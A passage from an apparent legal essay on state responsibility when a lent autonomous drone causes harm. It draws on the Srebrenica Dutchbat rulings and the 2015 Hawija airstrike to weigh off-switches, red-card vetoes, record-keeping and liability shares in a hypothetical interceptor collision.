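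The most useful ruling for questions about deactivating autonomous systems also concerns Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces took the town on 11 July 1995, and thousands of people sought refuge with Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion of UN peacekeepers there. Two days later, Dutchbat sent men away from its base, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. Relatives of three victims sued the Netherlands. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Nuhanovic vs the State of the Netherlands*, the state replied that Dutchbat was an organ of the UN because the state had placed it under UN command.

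The Court of Appeal in The Hague (2011) considered whether the UN or the Dutch state had given a specific instruction and, where neither had, which of them had the power to prevent the conduct. The Dutch government had taken part in decisions about withdrawing Dutchbat after Srebrenica fell. The judges concluded that the battalion would have obeyed an instruction from the government to let the men stay, and that the state therefore had effective control.

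The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) upheld the appeal rulings on Srebrenica. It held that conduct could be attributed to the Netherlands even if the state had not overridden the UN's chain of command, and that the same conduct could be attributed to both the UN and the Netherlands. The court refused the state's request for judicial restraint because such restraint would leave courts almost no scope to assess a contingent's conduct, but it accepted that judges must make allowance for decisions taken under great pressure in war. Dannenbaum (2012), in *Killings at Srebrenica, Effective Control, and the Power to Prevent Unlawful Conduct*, considers the appeal rulings important for international law, partly because the appeal court applied human rights obligations abroad.

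### Does holding an off switch create responsibility?

By this reasoning, a state that can stop a lent drone but doesn't might be responsible for what the drone does next. Two arguments lead to that conclusion, and they require different evidence.

A claimant could argue that the switch is evidence of effective control, which would make the drone's attack State A's own act. Alternatively, the claimant could accept that the attack was NATO's act but hold State A responsible for its officer's failure to press the switch. The International Law Commission counts omissions among the wrongful acts of states, and its draft rules on organisations include them too (International Law Commission, 2004). The second argument seems safer because the officer plainly acts for State A, so the claimant would only have to show that State A had a duty to intervene.

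The law of armed conflict can supply that duty. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack has to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Like NATO's governability clause, the article does not specify who must act. A natural reading would apply it to anyone with the authority and the means to cancel the attack. State B also has a duty to protect the lives of people on its own territory, so receiving a key from State A could add to its responsibilities as well as its powers.

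There are serious objections to taking the Dutch cases this far:

- *The Dutch did more than fail to act.* The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin stresses that the claims did not concern a failure to prevent genocide. They concerned particular civilians whom Dutch soldiers had made leave the base. An officer in State A who never touched the console is in a weaker position to be blamed.
- *Every lender keeps some power to prevent.* NATO members always retain full command. If that were enough, nearly everything a lent force did would be its owner's act, and Article 7 would hardly ever apply.
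- *A theoretical power may be useless in practice.* Dutch officials had hours, but State A's duty officer might have 15 seconds and a jammed link.
- *One country's courts decided the case.* Judges elsewhere need not follow them, and could prefer the test from *Behrami*.
- *States might refuse to hold a switch.* If a key brings liability, State B's lawyers may advise against accepting one, and State A's may prefer that nobody watches the screen.

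The last objection worries drafters most, but a state may still be responsible for a system it has no power to stop. In a later article, *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Boutin argues that states can be responsible before deployment if they fail to ensure that a system they are developing or buying complies with international law. By that argument, fielding a drone that nobody can call off may itself be the wrongful act. She also considers responsibility connected with the conduct of other states and private companies, which would include allies and suppliers.

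A state's ability to deactivate a system is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the state is responsible for an incident. The state risks being held responsible if it had a duty to intervene, its officer knew or should have known of the danger, and a working deactivation command could have reached the system in time.

Even if a court finds a state liable, it may not award the full loss. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court decided a case about some 350 men whom Dutchbat, the Dutch UN battalion at Srebrenica, had not offered the choice of staying in its compound. The court estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of escaping their killers had they stayed, and limited the state's liability to 10 percent of the damage. In a drone case, judges might similarly estimate the chance that a stop command would have worked had it been given. Tests of the drone's communications link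 would then be evidence for setting damages as well as for assessing safety.

### Hawija: a veto without the facts

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State (ISIS) car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Explosives stored there blew up and destroyed buildings far beyond the target. The aircraft were part of a coalition whose operations the United States led. The public learned only in 2019 that the Netherlands had carried out the strike.

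A Dutch commission of inquiry, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager, puts the toll at at least 70 civilians. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the peace organisation PAX, puts it at 85 or more, based on research in which PAX and its partners interviewed 119 victims and 40 other informants (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The commission thinks that displaced people were living near the factory and that their number can no longer be established, so an exact toll may be impossible to determine.

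American agencies supplied the intelligence. According to US Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the CIA confirmed from four human sources that the site was probably linked to ISIS, but noted a risk of collateral damage. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) adds that this remark concerned the residential neighbourhood next door. The Dutch officers who approved the strike never saw the CIA's remark, because the Americans shared such material only within the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. The commission found no sign that the Americans had singled out the Dutch.

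The Netherlands could have refused the attack through its two red card holders at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar. They used their influence to move it from nine in the evening to midnight, when fewer people would be around. They had no Dutch intelligence officer or military lawyer with them, although the Americans had described both posts as part of the expected staff and Denmark had filled both.

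The last chance to refuse also came earlier than parliament believed. Ministers had told members that the red card holder could call off an attack at any time and that the pilot checked the target again. The commission found that this was true of missions in close support of ground troops but not of a planned strike like Hawija. Planners had settled everything about that strike beforehand, and a pilot flying high at night could not see enough to judge the target.

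Nobody had properly estimated the danger from stored explosives. The standard collateral damage calculation left out secondary explosions. The defence minister told parliament in 2020 that experts had made an additional assessment, but the commission found no trace of it, and both red card holders said they had not made such an assessment.

The main conclusion of the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija in January 2025 was that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives, and that civilians died as a result. The commission repeated this in an addendum (2026). It judged that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk by attacking beside a residential area with limited intelligence, and that the Netherlands had also knowingly taken a risk by leaving its team in Qatar incomplete.

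The strike is fairly easy to attribute to the Netherlands because Dutch pilots dropped the bombs after Dutch officers had agreed. Article 6 does not transfer the act to the United States, which lacked exclusive control, and Article 7 does not apply because the coalition was not an international organisation. The United States may separately be responsible for its officers' part in choosing the target.

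It is much harder to determine whether the strike was unlawful. The Dutch government maintains that it was lawful and that the Netherlands is therefore responsible but not liable. It has refused individual compensation and spent about €4.5 million on rebuilding projects. Coalition members had made no common arrangement for claims, so each country had to deal with its own. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that eleven Iraqis, including Hawija's mayor, have sued. When Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans apologised in Iraq in January 2026, he spoke of "an error based on inaccurate intelligence" (Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026)).

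The argument from the power to prevent is harder to apply to Hawija. Dutch officers in Qatar had a veto but lacked the information that might have led them to use it, whereas those at Srebrenica knew that the men were in danger. Treating the veto alone as proof of fault would be too harsh, but a state that agrees to check an ally's targets without assigning people who can do so has a poor excuse for not knowing. The Dutch government has since promised to place such experts in future missions. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*, it also wants to agree with regular partners on reporting civilian casualties before a coalition forms.

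State A should do the same with its red card holder. An officer who sees only a track number and a countdown has too little information to judge an attack, even with the power to refuse it.

### What happened to the records

After each strike, the Dutch detachment commander filled in a form for military prosecutors, who must investigate when civilians may have died. The form for the Hawija strike recorded no suspicion of civilian casualties, although the commander had phoned the ministry within hours of the strike to say there might be some.

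The commission concluded that the commander should have written this on the form. A separate panel later cleared him, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). The panel found that commanders consistently recorded only what they or a partner had established as fact, and that only one of more than 500 forms mentioned suspected civilian deaths. This is a good defence of the commander, but it also shows a flaw in the practice, since prosecutors needed to hear of suspicions.

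A Dutch F-16 had filmed the damage the next morning, but the ministry told the commission that someone had recorded over the footage. The video turned up at Leeuwarden air base in March 2025, two months after the commission's report. An inquiry into the video blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, and found no evidence of intent. By the time the commission reopened its work, it had destroyed its interview records, as its rules required four weeks after publication, so it had to rely on an earlier analysis of them.

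Records matter even more for a shared drone, since there may be no pilot to interview. The parties to State A's loan should keep at least these:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The post, and the person in it, that held each authority at each moment | Whether NATO or State A had effective control |
| The drone's mode and software version, and who approved them | Whether a person approved the attack, and whose code shaped it |
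| The national rule and caveats that the network applied | Whether the attack stayed within the agreed limits |
| Sensor data, their source and their known weaknesses | Whether the error began with State C's radar |
| Approvals, refusals and red card decisions, with what the officer could see | What each officer knew |
| Stop requests and commands, including late and rejected ones, and the drone's response | Whether anyone had a real power to prevent the attack |
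| Warnings from engineers, pilots or local officials, and who read them | Whether a state should have known of the danger |
| Suspected civilian harm, separately from confirmed harm | Whether investigators need to start work |

The log needs to include requests to stop the system, even if the caller had no authority to order it. If an officer from State B phones the operator and the operator refuses to stop the system, that call may be the best evidence of what the operator knew.

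All the systems should also synchronise their clocks to a common source and record any drift. If State A's key log runs two seconds behind the air commander's console, investigators may get the order of an approval and a stop command wrong. An interceptor covers 140 metres in that time.

State A, NATO and State B should each hold a sealed copy of the evidence with a digital fingerprint, so that none of them can lose or alter the evidence on its own. If some of the data are secret, all three may need to clear an investigator to read them. The parties should keep everything until claims and appeals are over, rather than set a deletion date in advance.

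### The same collision under two sets of facts

Suppose that in peacetime an interceptor drone destroys an ultralight aircraft over State B and kills two people. The interceptors are guarding the power station after several stray drones crossed the border.

In the first version, State C's radar labels the aircraft as a drone with a two-metre wingspan. In fog, the interceptor's camera also measures the wingspan at less than three metres, so the software does not alert the red card holder. The operator at the air commander's console checks the map and approves the attack. The tests were sound, nobody has received a warning and nobody sees the mistake before the collision.

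In the second version, the company had told State A two days earlier that its latest update underestimates the size of aircraft in fog. State A has kept the drones flying and has not informed the air commander. State B's liaison officer recognises the ultralight 40 seconds before impact and takes 12 seconds to tell State A's duty officer, leaving 28 seconds. Sending a landing command takes two seconds and turning away takes four, but the duty officer decides to wait for the company's engineers.

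| Party | Error nobody could see | Warning ignored |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | The attack is probably its act under Article 7, but perhaps not a wrongful one | Still probably the author of the attack; its staff lacked the warning |
| State A | Little basis for blame beyond owning the drone | Responsible for hiding the fault and for not sending the command |
| State B | None | None; its officer raised the alarm |
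| State C | None, unless it knew its radar was unreliable | The same |
| Company and State D | A contract claim at most | The company gave its warning; nothing links State D to the fault |
| Officers | No crime | Possible discipline or a negligence charge in State A; a war crime is unlikely |

The second result holds even if the attack as a whole is not attributed to State A. State A's government knew of the fault, and its duty officer had the authority, a working key and 22 seconds to spare. If the log showed that a jammer had blocked every command, the officer's hesitation would have made no difference, but State A would still have to explain the silence about the update.

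Suppose instead that the link was working and experts put the chance of a successful stop at 80 percent. A court following the Dutch approach might hold State A liable for 80 percent of the loss because of the missing command. State A could still be liable for the rest for hiding the fault, because the air commander might otherwise have grounded the drones two days earlier.

The families may be able to claim without proving any of this. Under the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, the host normally settles claims for damage that a visiting force causes to people on its territory while on duty, provided the force is legally responsible under the host's law. If one visiting state alone is responsible, it pays 75 percent and the host pays 25 percent. On a €2 million award, State A would pay €1.5 million and State B €500,000. This arrangement does not cover war damage in hostilities to which the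 North Atlantic Treaty applies, so the two states should agree on a wartime scheme before the loan begins, including who pays the families during the investigation.
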